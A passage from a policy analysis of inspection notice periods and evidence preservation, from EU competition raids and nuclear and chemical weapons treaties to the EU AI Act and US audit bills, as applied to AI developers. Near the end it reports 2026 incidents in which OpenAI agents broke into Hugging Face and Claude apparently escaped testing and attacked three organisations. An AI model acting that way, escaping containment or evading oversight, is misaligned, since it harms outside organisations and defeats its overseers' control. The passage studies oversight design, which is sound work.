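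E.ON Energie said that the documents in the room had not changed. It suggested that the seal had been too old or that a cleaning product had affected it, and produced three expert opinions and sworn statements from the twenty people it said held keys. The Commission obtained the detergent the cleaners had used that night and had it tested. The EU courts upheld the fine. They held that the Commission had to prove that someone had broken the seal, at least through negligence, but not that anyone had entered the room. E.ON Energie then had to produce evidence against the finding. According to the court's press release on *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), seals would be useless if a company could defeat one just by saying it might have been defective.

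This goes much further than the knock-and-announce rule, which doesn't require anyone to account for what happens behind the door before police enter. A seal lets inspectors leave a site overnight and still learn whether someone interfered. A digital fingerprint of an AI developer's logs could serve the same purpose, and the developer would have to explain any mismatch. But routine software might have caused the mismatch, just as the cleaners might have disturbed the seal in Munich, so the inspector would need the skill to test the explanation. Both a seal and a fingerprint show only that something changed, and the inspector may never find out what was there before.

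### Deleted messages at a fragrance company

In 2023 the European Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), a maker of scents and flavourings, and asked to examine some employees' phones. A senior employee had already heard about the inspection and deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The company did not report this. The Commission's forensic specialists found traces of the deletion on the phone and recovered the messages, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024).

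IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped restore the data the same day. The Commission still fined it, because a company must take all appropriate steps to preserve evidence once it knows of an inspection, and IFF had produced an incomplete record even though the messages were later restored. The Commission initially set the fine at 0.3 percent of IFF's turnover, then halved it to €15.9 million for cooperation.

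The same document lists the Commission's other separate fines for interfering with inspections:

| Company | What happened | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | Broken seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | Broken seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors | Use of a blocked email account; diverted emails | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
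| IFF | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

The maximum fine for interference is 1 percent of turnover, while the fine for taking part in a cartel can reach 10 percent. Because of that gap, a company can gain by destroying evidence. Suppose a company expects the full 10 percent fine if the Commission proves its case, and knows that the Commission will notice any deletion but not whether it will recover the data. At the 0.3 percent rate that IFF faced before its discount, deletion would save the company money on average if it reduced the chance of the cartel fine by more than three percentage points. Even at the 1 percent maximum, a reduction of more than ten points would be enough.

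The real incentive is probably weaker, since the Commission has sometimes raised a cartel fine because of obstruction. The IFF employee also gained nothing by deleting the messages, because they were recovered, and a good chance of recovery may deter people more than the fine does. But the company pays the fine, and an employee with something to hide may care more about their own job. In the American mine cases, individuals went to prison. A penalty for AI developers would need to be large compared with what the company could lose if the logs survived, and might also have to apply to the person who deletes them.

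### Ordering a company to keep its records

The Commission has been considering whether it could sometimes secure evidence without a raid. In July 2025 it opened a consultation on revising Regulation 1/2003. The options included an express power to order companies to preserve information and a power to inspect business records wherever they are stored, without entering the company's premises. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

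Hogan Lovells reports that some of those consulted told the Commission preservation orders would be less intrusive than dawn raids and would clarify what a company has to keep. Others thought the existing duty was enough and feared the cost of changing their IT systems. BusinessEurope's *Revision of EU Antitrust Procedural Rules* (2025), from a business federation, opposed a free-standing power to order preservation. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025), from an American technology think tank, warned of burdensome requests and objected that inspecting data wherever it is stored would extend the Commission's rules beyond Europe. An AI developer with training clusters on several continents could make the same objection.

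A preservation order warns the company that someone is interested in its records. It should work well against carelessness and the automatic deletion of old logs. If the company is willing to destroy evidence, the order's effect depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught, much as it did with the notice above the shredder at Upper Big Branch. Remote inspection would work better against such a company, because officials could start copying before anyone at the site knew. But they would already need access to its systems, because a company that had to grant access first would know they were coming.

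## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections: notice measured in hours

The European Commission can inspect a company's offices without warning. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors seldom can, because they have to enter a country whose government could turn them back at the airport. The treaties they work under give the government notice, usually between two hours and a week, and rely on other measures to stop evidence from disappearing in the meantime.

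### How much warning a nuclear site gets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreements with it based on a model from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings on the same site as reactors the agency regularly visited. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors "complementary access" to places that routine inspections do not reach.

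The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both texts. They set these notice periods:

| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a sealed store or a plant other than a reactor, with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection anywhere else, including reactors | One week |
| Randomly chosen share of routine inspections | None |
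| Visit to check a state's first declaration or a plant's design | One week |
| Special inspection, when the agency finds the state's information inadequate | As soon as possible after consulting the state |
| Complementary access | 24 hours |
| Complementary access elsewhere on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases |

Neither text explains why the periods differ, but the danger of the material is probably one reason. A state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium into a weapon within weeks, whereas ordinary reactor fuel would need months of further enrichment. Travel is probably another reason, since the two-hour rule applies only when inspectors are already at the site and don't need a flight or a visa. That rule also closes the gap that Iraq had exploited, because an inspector who has finished at the reactor can ask to see the building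 next door the same afternoon.

A week's warning does less harm at a reactor than it would in a drug case, because the IAEA keeps accounts of the nuclear material and monitors it between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Like the seal on the door in Munich, these seals show whether something has been opened. A plant that had diverted fuel would have a week to explain the shortage, but that isn't long enough to make new fuel.

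A state may have some warning of unannounced inspections, because the agency tells it, whenever practicable, in which general periods to expect them. The state has also approved the inspectors beforehand and can send officials with them, as long as this causes no delay. In Switzerland, droit-bilingue.ch's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021) gives a plant up to two hours to let inspectors in after they arrive unannounced. Two hours would be little help to someone trying to hide a tonne of uranium, but it would give an AI developer plenty of time to delete logs.

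Under the Additional Protocol, if the agency has a question about a state's declaration or finds an inconsistency in it, it must let the state explain before it requests access. It can skip this step if it considers that delay "would prejudice the purpose for which the access is sought". That is probably the nearest thing in nuclear safeguards to the evidence-destruction exception, but the agency decides for itself, without having to show reasonable suspicion to a judge. Even when it skips this step, it must still give the 24 or two hours' notice, and it cannot draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer.

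The notice goes to a government, but the US government must pass it on. A federal statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires written notice to the owner or operator as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for complementary access. Under a regulation copied by LegalFix, the Commerce Department then asks whether the site consents, and seeks an administrative warrant if it has not agreed within four hours. The department can also send an advance team to help the site prepare, but may not have one available on only 24 hours' notice. If an AI treaty worked this way, a developer would learn of an inspection almost as soon as its government did.

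### Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had already tested its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with nuclear material, because Iran should have declared any such tests. Iran said that it had not, and that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had only made centrifuge parts.

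Inspectors asked to visit the workshop and take samples. Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol and argued that it did not have to let them. It later showed them part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but did not allow samples until August. By then the building had changed considerably. Iran said it was converting a storage facility into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned its board that the changes might affect the sample results.

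An inspector takes a sample by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. A laboratory looks for particles of uranium, often a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and measures how far each has been enriched. The samples from Kalaye contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas. It had earlier said that this gas had leaked from its containers.

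Iran had nearly six months' warning and rebuilt part of the site, but the inspectors still found evidence that its account was false. The particles did not show everything that had happened, though. Iran said the highly enriched ones had arrived on imported parts, and by 2005 the IAEA thought the evidence, on balance, supported this for most of them. Residue also does not always survive. At Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors took samples in June 2004. They found no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that any would have been very hard to detect after the demolition.

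A computing cluster leaves much less evidence behind. Training a model does not contaminate the chips, so an inspector who examined them a month later could not tell what they had been computing. Deleted files may remain on a drive until they are overwritten, but if the drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once. The closest counterparts to the uranium particles at Kalaye are probably records that other people keep, such as the power company's meter readings. Those can show that a cluster was busy, but not what it was doing.

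*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and a proposal that finds no substitute for this will copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation". One possible substitute is a record made deliberately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that a developer can later be asked to show that its declared work matches. Unlike the uranium at Kalaye, which was there whether or not anyone had planned an inspection, this record would have to exist before anyone gave notice.

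### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state request an inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these "challenge inspections". The requesting state must say what it suspects and why, including the information it relied on. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

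The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reprints the detailed rules. At a site that the state has never declared, if the inspectors arrive as early as the rules allow and the state then uses all the time it has, the visit goes like this:

| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
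| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The state has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 36 | The state has to accept the proposed perimeter or suggest another |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the monitoring of exits |
| 120 | The state has to let the inspectors inside |

Even with "12 hours' notice", five days can therefore pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Most of that time is for negotiating the perimeter, which can take up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. At most sites the state has already declared, it must admit them within 39 hours of the notice, on the same assumptions.

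While they wait, the inspectors can photograph and film the exits, keep traffic logs and ask to look inside departing vehicles. They can also take samples of air, soil and waste water from a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Once they are inside, they have 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

The procedure is weakest on the first day, because nobody has to record what leaves the site for up to 24 hours after the notice. For up to another 24 hours, the state may keep the records itself. Even after the inspectors take over the record-keeping, people and their private cars are exempt from inspection on the way out. The drafters may have accepted this because a chemical weapons plant is hard to dismantle in a day, and even harder to dismantle without leaving traces in the drains.

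At a data centre, a similar timetable might work for an inspector who only wanted to count chips. It would not protect the logs, or model weights that an employee could carry out on a drive. Watching the gates would achieve little unless the inspectors also watched the network connection, starting when they gave notice, not a day later.

### Managed access

The delay is partly to give the state time to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict what the inspectors test their samples for. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site. It can also have the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of searching them all. These measures are called managed access, and the Additional Protocol has a version for nuclear sites.

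The same covers could also hide a weapon. The convention therefore requires a state that conceals something to make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden object is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Under the Additional Protocol, managed access similarly must not stop the agency from getting "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

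The convention also allows a state to take account of its constitutional rules on searches and seizures. The United States can therefore honour the Fourth Amendment, but it must still allow as much access as it can and may not use its constitution to conceal a violation.

Some of these measures would suit an AI developer. An auditor could pick logs at random, which would keep most of them private and leave the company unsure which ones to clean up. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of most AI audits, which examine what is on them. A chemical inspector can work with the computers logged off because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. An AI company would instead have to separate the relevant files from its other secrets.

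*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) encourages companies to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less private information. The operator of such a site would have less to cover before a visit, and so would need less notice.

### An inspection nobody has requested

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In November 2026, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, described member states asking Sudan to explain allegations that it had secretly stockpiled chlorine for weapons. They were using the article of the convention that also provides for challenge inspections, but asking for an explanation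 is a milder step, and the report mentions no request to inspect.

Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW during much of the Syrian civil war, said that allegations of chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the convention. He said that a member should normally have requested a challenge inspection, but none was willing to. The OPCW looked into the allegations by other, improvised means.

States probably avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return. The IAEA's routine inspections avoid this problem because they don't imply suspicion. An AI regulator that could inspect a developer only after accusing it of wrongdoing might be just as reluctant, particularly if it depended on that developer's cooperation in its other work.

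So nobody knows whether the timetable would work against a state that was trying to cheat. The OPCW trains for such inspections, sometimes with live chemical agents, but a quick visit also depends on paperwork. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and about a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas that the convention requires.

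### Proposals for AI data centres

Since 2025 several researchers have tried to adapt these treaties to AI. They generally say more about what inspectors should look at than about how much warning a site should get.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make notice largely irrelevant at declared clusters, because governments would accept continuous checks there on how much the chips were being used. Inspectors would carry out some of these checks in person. If the checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

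Continuous checks do not help with undeclared clusters. For those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines inspections of suspect sites with satellite images and information from companies that supply data centres. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. It sets no notice period where it describes these inspections. The length of notice may not matter much if inspectors only need to find out whether a cluster exists.

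*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both periodic and surprise inspections as possible with current technology, though labour-intensive. Brundage and colleagues were less optimistic about their highest audit level, which includes such visits, but audits at that level must also detect active deception, which is much harder than counting chips.

Inspecting by video is cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials or accredited auditors use video calls, on a scheduled day, to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. An announced call should catch a buyer who has already resold the chips, but it might not catch one who can borrow them back for the day. The proposal therefore calls for safeguards against faked video and treats the calls as one part of a wider system.

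Two other proposals would have inspectors come only in some cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would rely on checks built into the chips, with an international body carrying out audits "when compliance is contested". The history of the challenge inspection suggests that this trigger may go unused, because somebody has to be willing to contest compliance. The same paper notes that the IAEA instead relies mostly on routine inspections, scheduled according to the type of plant and the amount of material there.

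*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to the police search. It proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, along with interviews and secure channels for whistleblowers. According to the paper, research is harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties covered. Only data centres and chips leave much of a physical trace, and AI research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors with such a warrant would be looking mainly for files, so even a brief announcement at the door could give people inside time to delete them.

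The plan nearest to current practice is a voluntary one. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and cite nuclear safeguards as one precedent. They list four options for timing: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses. They recommend continuous assessment, with periodic reviews until that is possible. They also warn that staff who know an evaluator is around may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator cannot see.

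## The European Union's access to AI models under the AI Act

The outside evaluators that Charnock and colleagues want to place inside AI companies would need an invitation. The European Commission no longer does. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) to let it evaluate the model. The AI Act calls such a company a provider. Before that date the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could only engage with providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

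The EU asked informally for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, The Next Web reported. Euronews' report that the EU had gained access, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), did not appear until September.

### Asking before testing

The procedure usually begins with a written request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider therefore knows roughly what the Commission is interested in.

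Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check compliance only if its information requests have produced too little information, so the provider has already had at least one warning. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. An evaluation for systemic risk doesn't require an earlier information request, and it may follow an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of outside experts.

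Even then, the provider hears about the evaluation before it starts, because the Commission has to send a request for access that states its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Officials can skip this dialogue if they fear it would prompt somebody to delete logs, much as nuclear inspectors can skip asking a state for an explanation. But Article 92 has no exception for cases where the request itself might prompt somebody to destroy evidence. The lawmakers seem to have assumed, like the judges in *Semayne's Case*, that most people comply once they know what the law requires.

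### What the evaluators can see

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions, as well as the deadline. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may include:

- application programming interfaces, through which the evaluators' software sends queries to the model
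- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is working
- internal access, up to everything that the provider's own employees have

Article 92 itself mentions only interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it, so a provider that wanted to protect its weights might argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Commission would probably win that argument, because "appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase.

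The list allows broad access, but to one model rather than the whole company. The infrastructure hosting a finished model may be in a different place from the cluster that trained it. Nothing on the list would clearly let officials account for all the computing a cluster had done or look for a model the provider had never declared.

The provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A resident auditor would need the same protection. But a company relies on such logs to notice when somebody copies its weights, so it has a legitimate reason to object. As a compromise, a neutral party could keep the log where the provider could not read it.

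The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, choosing them through a public call or a procurement procedure, or directly from its scientific panel. It can also keep a standing list, which is useful because a public call for experts to examine one company's model would warn that company. The Commission has to consider an expert's ties to providers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, but having worked for an AI company does not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime.

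### The deadline as a notice period

The regulation sets no minimum or maximum deadline for giving access. The provider must act "without undue delay" and within the time limit in the Commission's decision. That period starts on the next working day, so a provider that received a decision on a Friday with a one-day limit would apparently have until the end of Monday.

A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission must then consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. This is the closest the regulation comes to the evidence-destruction exception. If the Commission thinks the provider may delete something, it can set a short notice period and refuse to extend it, but it must still give notice.

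Some access could last much longer than a single visit. When a provider shares information through an interface in real time or near real time, the Commission decides how long the sharing continues. If that period is long, the Commission would effectively have continuous access to the information, and the provider would get notice only at the start. The AI Office may be interested in going further, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models.

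### If the provider refuses

Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access to a model faces a fine rather than police entry. The fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the same limit. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin as saying that refusing an information request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, gives companies the same warning.

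The same maximum fine applies to a breach of the main rules on models. A provider that blocks an evaluation to hide a breach therefore risks a fine as large as the one it is trying to avoid, unlike a company that obstructs a cartel investigation.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation does not list a risk to evidence as a ground. A lawyer might argue that losing evidence would damage a protected public interest, but the provision seems to be meant for dangerous models rather than the loss of logs.

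The provider's right to be heard comes late. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives those findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, without other people's business secrets, but a limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest in confidence. The regulation gives the provider no hearing before the Commission orders access, though the provider can challenge the order in the EU courts.

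### Changing the model before anyone looks

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a provider to keep its model or its records as they were when the request arrived. Developers often change their models for ordinary reasons. If a provider tightened its safety filters the week before evaluators logged in, the evaluators would test a safer product than the public had been using, much as inspectors at Upper Big Branch saw a safer mine.

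The Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This documentation describes the model and how the provider built and tested it, but would not normally include logs of what an agent did on a particular night. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. It could therefore be investigating an event long after the provider had lawfully discarded the logs.

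A provider that deleted logs after receiving a request might still be fined. Article 101 covers incomplete answers, and the Commission could argue that deleting the logs made the answer incomplete. It took a similar view in its case against the fragrance company IFF, though under competition law. The Commission could make a similar charge against a provider that passed off an altered model as the one on sale.

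The Commission might also prevent the problem through its own decision, which could name a version of the model, require a digital fingerprint of the weights and make it a condition of access that the provider not change them. The regulation lets the Commission set "conditions" but does not define the term, and no court has ruled on whether it covers such a requirement. The condition would bind the provider only once the decision arrived, which in a compliance check would be after at least one information request.

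### Inspections without notice, for AI systems

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now conduct on-site inspections. This power covers AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as chatbots, but not the models themselves. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) created it by adding Article 75a to the AI Act, and left Articles 91, 92 and 101 unchanged. The inspection power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking.

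Article 75a takes many of its powers from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), an earlier EU product safety law that allows "unannounced on-site inspections". The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection but doesn't have to tell the company until the inspection takes place. If the office opens a formal investigation, it has to notify the company, which would warn the company that an inspection might follow, so it may use its powers before opening one. A company that resists may face police and a national judge, under much the same rules as in a competition raid.

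| Power | Models | Systems under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Yes | Yes |
| Order access for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Arrive without notice | No | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order the company to keep data and documents | No | Yes |

The inspection power has limited reach over frontier developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But officials can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American developers train their models mostly in the United States. Staff at an office in Dublin might be able to open records stored in Texas. Officials may examine data on any medium, but Article 75a leaves it unclear whether they could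 insist on seeing those records.

An inspection must also concern the rules for systems. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now inspectors would mostly look into banned uses of AI or missing labels on AI-generated content. They could not properly use such a visit as a pretext to find out how a model had escaped from a test. If they came across evidence about the model, they could perhaps use it, because Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

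### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of the rules on models. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, Anthropic said, Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that in August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

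OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) for this. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the Commission's page on the panel. An alert from the panel would have given the Commission a clear ground to evaluate the models, but the reports do not mention one.

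Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but they would not give the Commission a new means of access to either company, because it can already order access to a model without opening proceedings.

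More than four months passed between the talks in July and Bloomberg's report. That was ample time for a company to delete logs if it wanted to, and the Act gave the Commission no express power to issue a preservation order for its investigation of the models. None of the reports suggests that either company deleted anything. In OpenAI's case, the Commission can compare the company's answers with Hugging Face's own logs and with the findings of the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in. It would have much less evidence for comparison if an incident never left the company's own systems. The Commission also has few staff for the number of companies it has to question. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

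### Whether the Act covers testing

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company is still using only for research, development or prototyping. If a model is outside the definition, the Commission cannot evaluate it under Article 92. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argued in October that the Commission therefore cannot act on them.

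Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion fits the incidents poorly, even though the agents attacked real organisations. The Act uses the phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, whereas these agents escaped.

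The answer may depend on which model escaped. If it was already on the market, or was a new version of one that was, the Commission can argue that the provider's duties continued during the test. If the provider had never released it, the lawyers' objection is much stronger. Training clusters are used mostly for unreleased models. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not order access to those models even with a month's notice.

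## Outside audits of AI developers in the United States

European officials cannot enter training sites in the United States. Illinois and the sponsors of a federal bill have chosen private auditors, rather than government inspectors, to check on American developers. Neither the Illinois law nor the bill sets a notice period, so how much warning a developer gets may depend on how people interpret their brief wording on access.

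### The access clauses

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed the safety plan that the Act requires. The company pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

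Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. In late November Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal. It would require a similar annual audit of any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's safety measures were good enough, while the annual auditor would mainly check that the company had followed its own plan.

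| | Illinois annual audit | Federal annual audit | Federal licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "access to all materials reasonably necessary" | "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" | "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" |
| Limits the developer may set | On-premises review; restrictions on notes and copying; confidentiality | The same | Reasonable protocols, "narrowly tailored" to protect business secrets |
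| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, if they are material |
| Fine for refusing access | Not expressly | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

The Illinois wording in the table comes from the engrossed bill, the version the state Senate passed. The House may have amended it before the governor signed it.

An Illinois company could argue that "materials" covers documents but not staff interviews or inspections of a working cluster. The auditor could reasonably reply that the Act requires the audit report to assess the company's internal controls and the senior staff responsible for them, which would be hard to do from documents alone. The federal bill avoids this dispute by explicitly including personnel and systems.

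Both texts limit access to what is "reasonably necessary" for the audit. An auditor checking whether a company followed its safety plan can probably ask for the logs of any tests promised in the plan. The auditor may find it harder to justify asking for an account of everything the training cluster ran.

In both kinds of annual audit, the developer may require the auditor to do all reading on its premises and may forbid copying. This protects trade secrets, but a ban on copying rules out the method that English courts and the European Commission use for digital evidence, which is to copy first and read later. An auditor who cannot copy a log will struggle to show that somebody has since changed it. The developer could let the auditor keep a digital fingerprint of each log so that later changes can be detected.

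### Notice, records and obstruction

Neither text mentions notice of an audit. The phrase "timely access" in the FRONTIER Act could bear on notice, but the Act does not define it, and a developer could argue that access after a week was timely. Brundage and colleagues mostly use "timely" to mean that auditors should have enough time for their work, prompt answers to their questions, and updated records after a company makes significant changes.

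"Upon request" means that a licensed verifier has to ask before it gets access, but it could ask at the reception desk, much as *Semayne's Case* required the sheriff to ask at the door. If the developer refused, the verifier could not force its way in, but it could refer the refusal to the U.S. Attorney General, who could sue for a fine and an injunction. The developer would have more than enough time to delete logs before a court ruled.

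The bill could allow a surprise visit in one way. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require an extra assessment "at any time", for example after a serious incident. The order could go either to the developer or to a licensed verifier. If it went only to the verifier, the bill would not require anyone to tell the developer until the verifier asked for access. The drafters may not have intended this. The Commerce Department could settle the matter in its regulations, since the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments.

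The bill does include a notice rule with an exception for a different power, the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too close to wait, but would have to explain why in writing. The knock-and-announce rule has the same structure, but the bill makes an exception only for danger, not for the destruction of evidence.

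Neither text gives officials the power to inspect a site. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit report with the developer's redactions. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could also ask for a licensed verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials.

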